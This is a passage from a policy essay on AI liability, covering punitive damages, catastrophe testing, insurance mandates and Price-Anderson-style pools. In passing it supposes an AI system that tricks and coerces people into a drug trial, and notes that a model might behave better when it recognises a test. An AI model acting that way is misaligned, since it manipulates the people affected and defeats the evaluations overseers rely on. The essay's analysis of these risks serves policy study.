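Weil's main example is the AI system that tricks and coerces people into a drug trial. Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million, and the court finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. N is therefore $2 billion. If these are the only claims, each participant is owed one hundredth of the total compensation and the elasticities cancel out, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages.

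The elasticities matter when a developer causes more than one kind of harm. Suppose the same system also overcharges customers by $10 million. The elasticity is 1 for precautions against manipulating people and 0.2 for precautions against wrong prices, for an average of 0.6. The participants would then receive about $1.67 billion in punitive damages and the customers about $333 million. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it is now awarded for the injuries that reveal more about the larger danger.

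Courts would also have to decide how large a harm must be before damages for it can't be collected. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil said his paper used a threshold of $1 trillion, although he understood that existing insurance policies stop at around $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for a developer that showed it could buy more insurance.

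### How evaluations would supply N

Weil suggests that courts use model evaluations to estimate N. Testers would list the ways a model might cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, the chance that the model would do it if it could, and the harm that would follow. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of being able to bring down a power grid and a 1 per cent chance of doing so if it can, and the outage would cause $1 trillion of damage, that scenario adds $2 billion to N.

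This would give catastrophe tests a financial value they now mostly lack. A test showing that the chance of such an ability was 5 per cent would cut N from $2 billion to $500 million, reducing the punitive damages after a smaller accident. A test showing that it was 80 per cent would raise N to $8 billion, which would be a reason to fix the model or delay its release, but the possibility of such a result is also a reason not to run the test. Weil tries to prevent this by basing N on what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model. A developer could not then keep N low by not running the test, provided the court could tell what the test would have shown.

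Courts might not be able to tell. Suppose testers put a model 1,000 times in a situation where it could attack the grid, and it never does. With 95 per cent confidence, that result rules out only attack rates above about 0.3 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is able to succeed, N could be anywhere from zero to $600 million, even if the model met such a situation only once in real use. The model might also behave better when it recognises a test. As Weil says, the total is only a lower bound because it leaves out any route to catastrophe that nobody thought to test.

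Weil told Filan that juries would hear experts from both sides and needn't get each case right, because developers would take enough care if awards matched the risk on average. He adds that a regulator also has to estimate these risks to decide which precautions are worth requiring, and has to do so before anything has gone wrong. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the numbers are uncertain. The point about averages works less well when an award exceeds what the developer can pay, because awards that are too high then no longer make up for awards that are too low.

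### When the warning never comes

Punitive damages can work only if a smaller harm happens before a larger one and someone wins a case over it. Weil accepts that they would fail if developers expected few such cases. Weil defines C_T as the compensation the developer could have expected to owe, but also suggests using the harm the system actually did, which would be easier to measure. The two measures can give very different awards, so how soon punitive damages fail depends on which one courts use.

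In the three-hazard example, N is 0.1 per cent of $5 trillion, or $5 billion. If a court treats the litigated injuries as a warning of the catastrophe, the developer has a 25 per cent chance of facing the punitive award, because there is a 50 per cent chance that the injuries happen and a 50 per cent chance that the victims are then paid. If C_T is the actual $1 billion of harm, the award is $5 billion, and the developer pays $1.25 billion on average. If C_T is the expected compensation of $250 million, the award is $20 billion, and the developer pays the full $5 billion on average.

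Suppose also that the injuries test leads only to a filter, which halves the injuries but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged.

| Punitive award | Value of injuries test to developer | Value of catastrophe test to developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $125 million | $12.5 million |
| $5 billion, based on actual harm | $750 million | $637.5 million |
| $20 billion, based on expected compensation | $125 million | $2.51 billion |

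With the smaller award, the developer gains more by suppressing the warning than by reducing the danger. The filter doesn't reduce expected punitive damages under the larger award, because halving the chance that the developer has to pay doubles the award. The catastrophe test then ranks first, and the developer values it at roughly its value to society.

This solution has two weaknesses. First, a filter that stopped every injury would also stop every lawsuit, saving the developer the full $5 billion without making a catastrophe any less likely. Second, awards based on expected compensation grow as warnings become rarer. If the developer faced a paid case only one time in 20, the award would be $100 billion, twice what it could pay. Halving the risk of catastrophe would lower the award to $50 billion, which would still take everything the developer had, so the catastrophe test would again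 be worth only about $12.5 million.

Weil sees no strong reason to think that warnings will be rare, or that developers will find it cheapest to prevent small harms in ways that don't reduce the large risk. The elasticities are meant to address the filter problem by reducing awards for injuries that developers can prevent without making the system safer. This weakens the incentive to suppress those injuries, but it doesn't help if no other harm serves as a warning. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with an economic model of AI liability. They found that making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can benefit society, but that no liability rule leads to fully efficient research on extreme risks, where regulation can do better.

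### Constitutional limits

Existing American law would block most of these awards. To win punitive damages, a claimant must usually show malice or recklessness, which few could prove against a developer that had tried to be careful. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. But they could not remove the limits on punitive damages that the US Supreme Court has found in the Constitution's due process guarantee.

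The leading case is *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). The insurer State Farm had refused to settle claims against a customer, Curtis Campbell, after a fatal car accident, which left him facing a judgment far above his policy limit. A Utah jury awarded the Campbells $2.6 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut these to $1 million and $25 million, but the state's supreme court restored the $145 million. The US Supreme Court rejected that award and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. It added that when compensation is substantial, an equal amount of punitive damages may be the most a court can allow.

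In Weil's drug-trial example, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation. If the limit were nine times, punitive damages would be $90 million instead of $2 billion, and the developer would pay for less than a twentieth of the risk it had run. In the three-hazard example, the injuries cost $1 billion, which is clearly substantial. If punitive damages there were limited to the amount of the compensation, the award would be $1 billion, and halving the risk of catastrophe would not reduce it.

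Weil notes that some precedents allow higher ratios. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages in a business dispute over $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the claimant millions. That helps because it shows that a court may count harm that never happened. But in a 2007 case brought by a smoker's widow against Philip Morris, the Court explained that it had meant potential harm to the claimant. It also ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, and almost all of N is possible harm to such people.

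So Weil's formula would probably fail in its full form even if a state legislature adopted it. A legislature might do better to make developers pay the state a civil penalty for taking uninsurable risks. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but the penalty would not have to be a small multiple of one claimant's loss.

### Should liability come first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should fill the gap until governments regulate frontier AI, and should support that regulation afterwards. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and judges sometimes limit a company's liability because the total would be enormous. Liability also relies on developers to judge their own risks. The company that most underestimates the danger will worry least about being sued, so it may release the most dangerous models.

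Weil replies that legislators could announce strict liability and punitive damages in advance, so that developers needn't wait for a court to act. They could also require insurance, which would involve an insurer more cautious than an overconfident founder. Weil accepts that liability can't handle the pressure that one company's progress puts on its rivals, and that it works poorly against foreign developers. He would use regulation for those problems but keep liability at the centre, because regulators can enforce known precautions but aren't good at making companies discover new ones.

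They also disagree about innovation. A developer doesn't collect all the benefits of its model, so making the developer pay for every harm could discourage useful work. Weil would address this with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy for AI development would not stop a developer from making its chatbot refuse sensible questions about medicine doses if each answer risked strict liability.

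Ramakrishnan has become more doubtful about relying on lawsuits since publishing the article "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI" in September 2024. He now thinks regulation is urgent, because dangerous capabilities are emerging and the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating them.

Ramakrishnan also suggests linking damages to testing. A developer that lost a case would pay extra if it had not hired independent evaluators to look for the kind of harm involved, or if it had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used. When a developer could pay for the harm, this would make skipping a test expensive. In a catastrophe, extra damages would not increase what the company paid, so he proposes also making its directors and senior managers personally liable. They could pay only a tiny part of the loss, but a manager who might lose everything would have a strong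 reason to approve a $10 million test. Even so, he doubts that these changes would be enough.

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball argues that open-ended liability could end the dynamism of American software. Software companies have mostly avoided lawsuits by disclaiming responsibility in their contracts. Ball suggests letting AI systems negotiate a new contract for each use. These contracts would divide the risk between developer and customer and might compensate outsiders, and in return developers would be protected from tort claims. Customers would need good evaluations to know what they were agreeing to, so the system would encourage testing, but mainly for harms that matter to customers.

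Ball says his contracts probably would not cover catastrophes. He also doubts that liability does much to prevent them, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs. Larger damages would not solve this problem, which is separate from inability to pay. Ball's alternatives include a regulator, or industry standards that shield compliant companies from lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of this kind of protection because it gives companies less reason to go beyond the standard.

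### New laws and bills

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property, and lost or corrupted personal files. They must show that the product was defective, but they do not have to show that the company was careless. If a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

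These rules should make developers place more value on tests for injuries to users, but they will do much less to encourage tests for the other hazards. Only individuals can claim, so a business could not use the directive to recover its losses from a computer worm. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a company is also not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, which weakens the incentive to invent new tests. The directive removes member states' former option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries at €70 million or more, but what victims can recover is still limited by what the company can pay.

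The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people prove negligence by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume causation in some cases. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

American legislators have mostly focused on harms that people already sue over. One California law bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Ramakrishnan also lists a Michigan bill that would allow punitive damages for children harmed by such chatbots, and a Florida bill with damages of up to $10,000 per violation. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue developers under rules based on product liability. All of these measures would tend to raise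 the priority of tests for injuries to users.

Other proposals would reduce liability. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many claims over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how it designed and tested its model, but it could qualify without testing for catastrophes. The same year, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Weil (2025) opposed the ban in *The Case for AI Liability*. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

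Developers stated their own views most clearly on an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that it would slow innovation and that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for changes that would limit enforcement before any harm had happened and rely more on liability afterwards. These changes would have left companies freer to design their own tests, but made the bill depend more on the threat of a lawsuit after a catastrophe. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

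## Compulsory insurance and what insurers test for

Raising damages can't make a developer pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance eases that limit because victims can also collect from the insurer. It also gives the insurer a reason to care how well the developer tests its models, and a developer that needs insurance to operate would have to take the insurer's concerns seriously.

### When required cover makes firms more careful

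*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two rules for people who might cause more harm than they could pay for. The first bars anyone with less than a minimum amount of wealth from taking part in a risky activity. The second lets them take part if they buy enough liability insurance to make up the difference.

Suppose someone with $100,000 does something that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but their own expected loss is only $1,000, because a court can take no more than $100,000. If the law requires them to buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. The table extends Shavell's example to show how much they would save by lowering the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

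| | Premium | Saving from the lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | None | $100 |
| $500,000 of cover, insurer sees precautions | $5,000, falling to $4,500 | About $590 |
| $500,000 of cover, insurer can't see precautions | $5,000 either way | $95 |

When the insurer can see precautions, taking them saves this person nearly six times as much as before. When it can't, the premium is the same whether or not the person takes them, and paying it leaves only $95,000 to lose, so the person has slightly less reason to be careful than with no insurance. Insurance weakens that incentive much more when it covers losses the person could have paid. In Shavell's example, someone with $200,000 faces a $100,000 claim and has $80,000 of cover, so an accident would cost them only $20,000 of their own money.

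Requirements can also keep people out of worthwhile activities. Cover for the full $1 million would cost $10,000, so someone with $8,000 couldn't buy it, even if the activity was worth $15,000 to them. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best requirement may be for less than the full harm. This is less of a problem for companies that can borrow against expected profits.

A wealth requirement avoids moral hazard, but it doesn't make those who meet it more careful. If frontier developers had to own at least $20 billion, some start-ups would have to leave the market, but the richest developers would test as before. Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement beats the best wealth requirement when insurers can observe care, but that either may be better when they can't.

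He also argues that both kinds of requirement tend to do more harm than good when a firm's victims are its own customers, who can consider the risk when deciding what to buy. The case for compulsory insurance is therefore strongest for harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a computer worm.

In the three-hazard example, the developer could pay $50 billion. Requiring it to carry another $20 billion of cover, about the most insurers could offer, would raise the catastrophe test's value to the developer from $12.5 million to $17.5 million if the insurer could see its tests. The injuries test would still be worth far more, at $125 million. If the insurer covered injury claims in full and couldn't see the tests, the injuries test would be worth nothing to the developer, because the insurer would pay every claim and charge the same premium whether or not the developer ran the test. Cover without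 inspection could therefore weaken testing for ordinary harms while hardly changing testing for catastrophes.

### Leaking fuel tanks and abandoned oil wells

In the late 1980s the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly filling stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that insured owners for a flat fee, typically about $100 a year per tank, and paid for the rest with a fuel tax. An owner with an old, rusting tank paid the same as one with a new fibreglass tank. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995.

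Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in the three states over 14 years. After Michigan's change, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 per cent relative to the other two states. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

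Private insurers' prices gave owners a reason to replace bad tanks before they leaked. In 2004 one insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank saved its owner over $5,300 in premiums across 30 years, after allowing for interest, and cost at most about $3,000 more to buy. Another insurer refused to cover a typical unprotected steel system from 1975.

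This is good evidence, because the privately insured owners weren't a self-selected group of careful ones. The state funds were so cheap that practically every owner used one where it existed. The main doubt is whether privately insured owners hid leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because owners risked a fine of $11,000 a day for not reporting a leak, and buyers usually test a site's soil before the sale.

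Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied oil and gas companies in Texas, where a small driller could go bankrupt and leave the state to clean up its wells. Drillers are supposed to post a bond, a financial guarantee that pays for the clean-up if they don't. Before 2001 they could instead pay the state a fee of 3 per cent of the bond's value or pledge personal property. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of a later bill, a 2001 law raised the fee to 12.5 per cent, abolished the property option, and set the fee option to end in 2004. That pushed drillers towards private cover, whose price depended partly on their safety record, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

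After the change, small companies produced less and their environmental records improved substantially. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Some high-cost drilling stopped altogether, but Boomhower notes that that drilling may have done more harm than good. The requirement seems to have changed which companies drilled as well as how carefully they did it, much as Shavell's model predicts.

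Texas is the closer parallel to AI because its drillers could use bankruptcy to escape liability. Michigan's owners already had insurance, so the fall in leaks there shows the benefit of pricing risk rather than of insurance itself. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) do argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can work for tank owners where other policies fail, because small firms can escape fines through bankruptcy and firms ignore safety mandates.

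Oil and gas companies have also avoided weak requirements. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that the bonds required in 11 of 13 states were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that companies often transfer low-revenue wells, especially to firms with lower revenues, and that transferred wells are less likely to be plugged. If an AI insurance law applied only to the largest developers, they might likewise transfer risky models to smaller companies.

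Tanks and wells are also much easier to insure than AI models. An insurer can learn a tank's age and material from a form, and can use data from thousands of leaks a year to estimate how much they matter. No insurer has similar data on AI catastrophes.

### Which AI risks insurers will cover

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list six conditions that make a risk suitable for private insurance:

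- The loss happens by chance.
- The insurer can estimate how likely and how large it is.
- Different customers' losses are mostly independent, so the premiums of the many who have no loss can pay for the few who do.
- The largest possible loss has a limit.
- A premium high enough for the insurer is low enough for the customer.
- The customer doesn't cause the loss on purpose or stop trying to prevent it.

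House fires meet all six criteria reasonably well. A pandemic started with a model's help would fail at least two, because nobody can estimate its probability with confidence and the loss could exceed the capital of the whole insurance industry.

Leung and colleagues sort 55 threats from AI into four groups and compare each threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gives 1,430 combinations. In their public materials, insurers addressed 461 of these. They promised cover in 243, excluded it in 91 and left it unclear in 127.

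| Group | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Openly covered | Made-up answers, copyright infringement, leaked data | Losses are mostly separate and limited |
| Unclear under older policies | Staff using unapproved AI tools, attacks that run up computing bills | Insurers can't easily assess the risk or who is at fault |
| Excluded by some insurers | AI-written building designs | Those insurers don't want the risk, though others may |
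| Outside ordinary insurance | A fault in one model that many companies use, a company's lies about its AI | Losses arrive together, or someone causes them deliberately |

These results probably overstate how much cover exists, because Leung and colleagues relied on what insurers advertise, and the contracts may cover less. They also describe a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents, which found that cover bears little relation to what goes wrong. Seven products cover losses from models that become less accurate over time, although the study recorded no such incidents. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem.

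The threats that policies explicitly cover closely resemble those a law firm's red team would list. The threat most relevant to a frontier developer, a fault in a model that many companies use, is in the last group. If one bad update causes losses at thousands of businesses, their insurers all receive claims at once. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers such losses across many customers.

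Insurers have also been withdrawing from AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies on 1 January 2026. *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could rule out a claim over a product that merely contains AI. AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, so less cover may have disappeared than the filings suggest.

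The largest developers have trouble buying insurance too. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much coverage as its lawsuits might require. It adds that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims instead.

In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, more than 90 per cent of businesses said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums for it. Demand among businesses that use AI therefore isn't the obstacle. There are also hints of adverse selection in the results, meaning that the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy. A mandate would reduce this problem because safer companies would also have to buy cover.

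### What an AI insurer checks

Shavell's results make it crucial whether insurers can see how careful their customers are. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says insurers mostly can't at present, because they don't know which models a customer runs, how it controls them, or whether the safeguards it describes exist. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check such things.

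The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, is trying to solve this problem. It offers up to $50 million of cover for AI agents, tied to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard's six parts are data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Much of it concerns the losses that the insurance covers, which, according to Leung and colleagues, include made-up answers, copyright infringement and data leaks.

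AIUC-1 also goes beyond those losses. Its section on society requires safeguards against using an agent for cyberattacks or to make weapons of mass destruction, although such misuse could do far more than $50 million of damage. But a company that sells a customer-service agent can meet that requirement without testing what the underlying model could do with its safeguards removed, which only the model's developer can easily do.

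In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want insurers to do much more testing. Insurers would run or require performance tests and red teaming before selling a policy, repeat them during its term, and use the scores to set premiums. They argue that past claims are a poor guide to AI because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, and that test scores could stand in for the missing claims data.

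This would give many AI companies a direct financial reason to test. But Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at upstream model providers, because these could hit too many customers at once. Three providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments. An insurer that followed both pieces of advice would test customers' agents carefully but have little reason to test for serious flaws in the models they share.

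### Why a small policy keeps the same ranking

An insurer gains from a test only if the test reduces claims that its policy would pay. If the policy pays at most L, the value of a test to the insurer is

Δp × q × min(H, L)

This is the developer's formula with the policy limit in place of the developer's ability to pay. The table applies it to the three hazards, first for a $100 million policy that covers all of them and then for a $2 billion policy that covers only catastrophes.

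| Hazard | $100 million policy for everything | $2 billion policy for catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Litigated injuries | $12.5 million | Nothing |
| Catastrophe | $25,000 | $500,000 |
| Diffuse loss | $500,000 | Nothing |

With the smaller policy, the injuries test is worth 500 times as much to the insurer as the catastrophe test, compared with ten times as much for the developer. It is also the only one of the three tests that would save the insurer more than its $10 million cost. If the policy excluded catastrophes, the insurer would have no financial reason to ask about them.

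Trout warns against a law that would make many AI companies carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms while letting insurers write exclusions. Insurers would compete by selling policies cheaply and wait to learn the risks from claims. That approach is reasonable for wrong refunds, but it doesn't work for a disaster that may happen only once. The largest developers would probably use captives, which are insurance companies that they own and that insure only them. A captive would have little reason to demand anything its parent didn't already want to do.

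### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only for catastrophic risks named in law. Each developer would need perhaps $2 billion or more in cover. The insurer could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. It would also need a high financial strength rating and could not be a captive insurer.

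Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such policies. Based on conversations with people in the industry, Trout expects a few to offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit, and almost none to offer more than about $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and to threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't.

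This plan could work despite the calculation above, because the insurer wouldn't have to pay for the catastrophe test. It could make the test a condition of cover, and a developer that couldn't legally operate without cover would have to run it. No insurer would spend $10 million of its own money on a test that saves it only $500,000 with a $2 billion limit, or $5 million with a $20 billion limit. An insurer that covers only catastrophes also has no injury claims to distract it.

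Premiums could be a stronger incentive to test than expected claims. At the risk assumed in the example, a fair price for a $2 billion catastrophe policy would be $1 million. If insurers charged the 6 to 10 per cent that Trout mentions for smaller policies, the policy would cost between $120 million and $200 million. Most of that would be a charge for not knowing the risk. A $10 million test that persuaded the insurer to charge 6 instead of 10 per cent would save the developer $80 million in premiums. But a bad result could raise the premium, so the insurer would need to require the test and see the result, good or bad.

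The insurer would have no more reason than the developer to care how far the damage from a disaster exceeded the policy limit. Trout thinks this matters little if the limit is high enough, because firms' safety efforts probably don't change much beyond some level of damage. That is plausible for a test that makes any disaster less likely, but it isn't true of the containment drill, which only reduces the damage. The insurer would lose $2 billion with or without the drill.

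Liability law also affects which tests an insurer wants. If one insurer covered every frontier developer and helped invent a better test, courts applying negligence might start to expect all of them to use it, and any that didn't would be easier to sue. Trout concludes that such an insurer might help the worst developers catch up but have less interest in raising the standard for everyone. He prefers strict liability, which makes real safety measures more useful and legal manoeuvres less useful.

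A list of named risks can omit an important one. Trout's review of past disasters suggests that insurers price the risks they foresee fairly well, as with nuclear accidents, but they failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001. He therefore suggests that the law could require the insurer to look regularly for new threats. His plan does not address diffuse harm, which he accepts will always be hard to insure.

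### Insurers' record as regulators

Legal scholars disagree about whether insurers usually make their customers safer. In Trout's account, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue are the leading optimists. They argue that an insurer, much like a regulator, studies how accidents happen, decides which precautions are worth taking, and checks whether customers take them. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout and colleagues add that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

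Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more sceptical. Trout reports their examples of insurers that underpriced policies to win customers, encouraged box-ticking or helped customers hide information. Competition can also discourage insurers from improving safety. If an insurer pays to develop a new AI test that makes a customer safer, a rival that spent nothing on it can offer that customer a lower premium.

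Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw lessons for AI from cyber insurance, including from the way lawyers suppressed findings about attacks. They expect insurers to find it very hard to price the risk of a particular AI company. Premiums would depend mostly on things that are easy to check, such as the company's size and the industry that uses its product, so insurers would not be observing what Shavell calls care.

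Trout replies that even a crude premium makes a company pay something for the risk it creates, which could discourage it from releasing models too quickly or too widely. Insurers can also demand precautions without knowing exactly how much each one reduces risk, as cyber insurers do when they require more than a password to log in. But if a premium depends only on a developer's size, the developer pays the same whichever tests it runs. The choice of tests would then depend entirely on the conditions in the policy, and someone at the insurer would have to know enough to write them.

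That is the best argument for a specialist. Trout says that even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can be good at reducing losses, and that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants and isn't a mutual, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, just as nuclear companies have borrowed staff from one another. But its owners would be the companies it was supposed to restrain, and they might prefer undemanding tests if they all wanted to release models quickly.

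The evidence on pollution insurance is mixed but somewhat encouraging. Trout reads it as showing that cover for frequent, minor pollution can make firms less careful, while cover for catastrophic pollution makes them more careful. His evidence on catastrophes includes the study of Michigan's fuel tanks, where an average leak cost about $125,000 to clean up. Leaks of that size are very different from a disaster that no insurer has ever seen, so the finding may not apply to one.

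Several of the people arguing for AI insurance would profit from it. AIUC sells both insurance and the standard behind its audits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has co-authors from AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, the insurance broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Only its lead author endorses everything in it. Leung and colleagues say they have no financial interest in the insurers they discuss.

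These interests are a reason to be wary of the more hopeful forecasts, such as the claim by Trout and colleagues that businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI insurance by 2030. They also add credibility to the same report's warning that biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI will need purpose-built institutions, possibly including government support.

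## Industry pools and government cover

The United States has had an institution of this kind for nuclear power since 1957. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year because electricity companies had largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Act makes reactor owners pay for any harm a nuclear accident does to the public, but it limits the total and spreads most of the bill across the industry.

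### How Price-Anderson divides the bill

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for a large reactor:

| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Contributions after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
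| Surcharge of 5 per cent | The same owners | $0.8 billion |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Congress decides | Not fixed |

The insurance is cheap. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Owners pay the contributions only if an accident happens, and then no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims might have to wait until the seventh year for the last of the money.

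The scheme deals with two problems that AI claimants would face. After a severe release of radiation, owners give up most of their legal defences, which brings q, the chance of payment, close to one. Owners also can't easily move their assets out of reach. Federal rules in the eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* require them to show every year that they could pay their contributions, for example with a bank's letter of credit. If an owner doesn't pay, the NRC can pay instead, take a claim over the owner's property and suspend its licence.

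No American nuclear accident has yet led to claims larger than the private insurance could cover. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and came to about $71 million, including legal costs. The Congressional Research Service calculates that an American accident involving three reactors, like Fukushima, would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, but damages to the public from Fukushima have passed $90 billion.

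Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents or pay for them in full. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of money, perhaps sooner than they would through ordinary lawsuits. Both are right, but the critics' argument about safety is stronger. In the three-hazard example, the catastrophe test was worth $12.5 million to a developer that could lose $50 billion. If a similar law capped the developer's liability at $16.3 billion, the test would be worth about $4 million, less than half its cost.

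The contributions give an owner little incentive to prevent an accident at its own plant, because the owner would pay the same amount per reactor if the accident happened at someone else's. They do give every owner a stake in how safely the others operate. Each owner also has a strong reason to protect its own plant, which is worth far more than the contribution.

### Who watches the reactors

The $500 million policies come from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool whose premiums depend partly on its own inspections. Trout reports that the pool's inspection ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a private safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. That suggests the inspectors are measuring something real. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation,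 while the leading government-commissioned estimate was once in 20,000. The NRC's 1992 review of the actual record showed that the insurers' estimate had been closer.

It's hard to say how much of this monitoring the Act caused, because the NRC also inspects reactors and can shut them down, and the industry founded its inspection body in response to Three Mile Island. The government's charge for backing the scheme was much cruder. It was a fixed rate multiplied by a plant's maximum power, so, as Trout points out in his 2024 paper, it could not have encouraged care in anything except the choice of plant size.

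The Price-Anderson Act mainly changes who pays for a nuclear accident. A similar law for AI would change a developer's tests only if an insurer, a regulator or the other developers demanded better ones.

### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), the law student Ben Gil Friedman proposes that when one frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the others should pay the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, calculated from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The proposal is based on state funds that use money from other insurers to pay an insolvent insurer's claims. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's model bill on strict liability, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would divide the cost only among developers that helped build the same AI model.

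Suppose developer A causes $200 billion of harm but can pay only $50 billion, so its four rivals must pay the other $150 billion. Suppose also that a new test at A would lower the chance of this disaster from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, and that victims win half the time. The table shows what the test would save each company on average.

| Developer | Share of rivals' risk | Bill after the disaster | Value of A's test |
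|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | $50 billion | $12.5 million |
| B | 40% | $60 billion | $15 million |
| C | 30% | $45 billion | $11.25 million |
| D | 20% | $30 billion | $7.5 million |
| E | 10% | $15 billion | $3.75 million |

Developer A values the test the same as before, because it still loses everything it has. But its rivals, which previously had no legal reason to care about the test, now value it at a combined $37.5 million. If the test cost $20 million, A would not run it alone, but the rivals would gain by paying for it. Shared liability therefore changes which tests A runs only if the rivals can persuade, pay or force A to run them.

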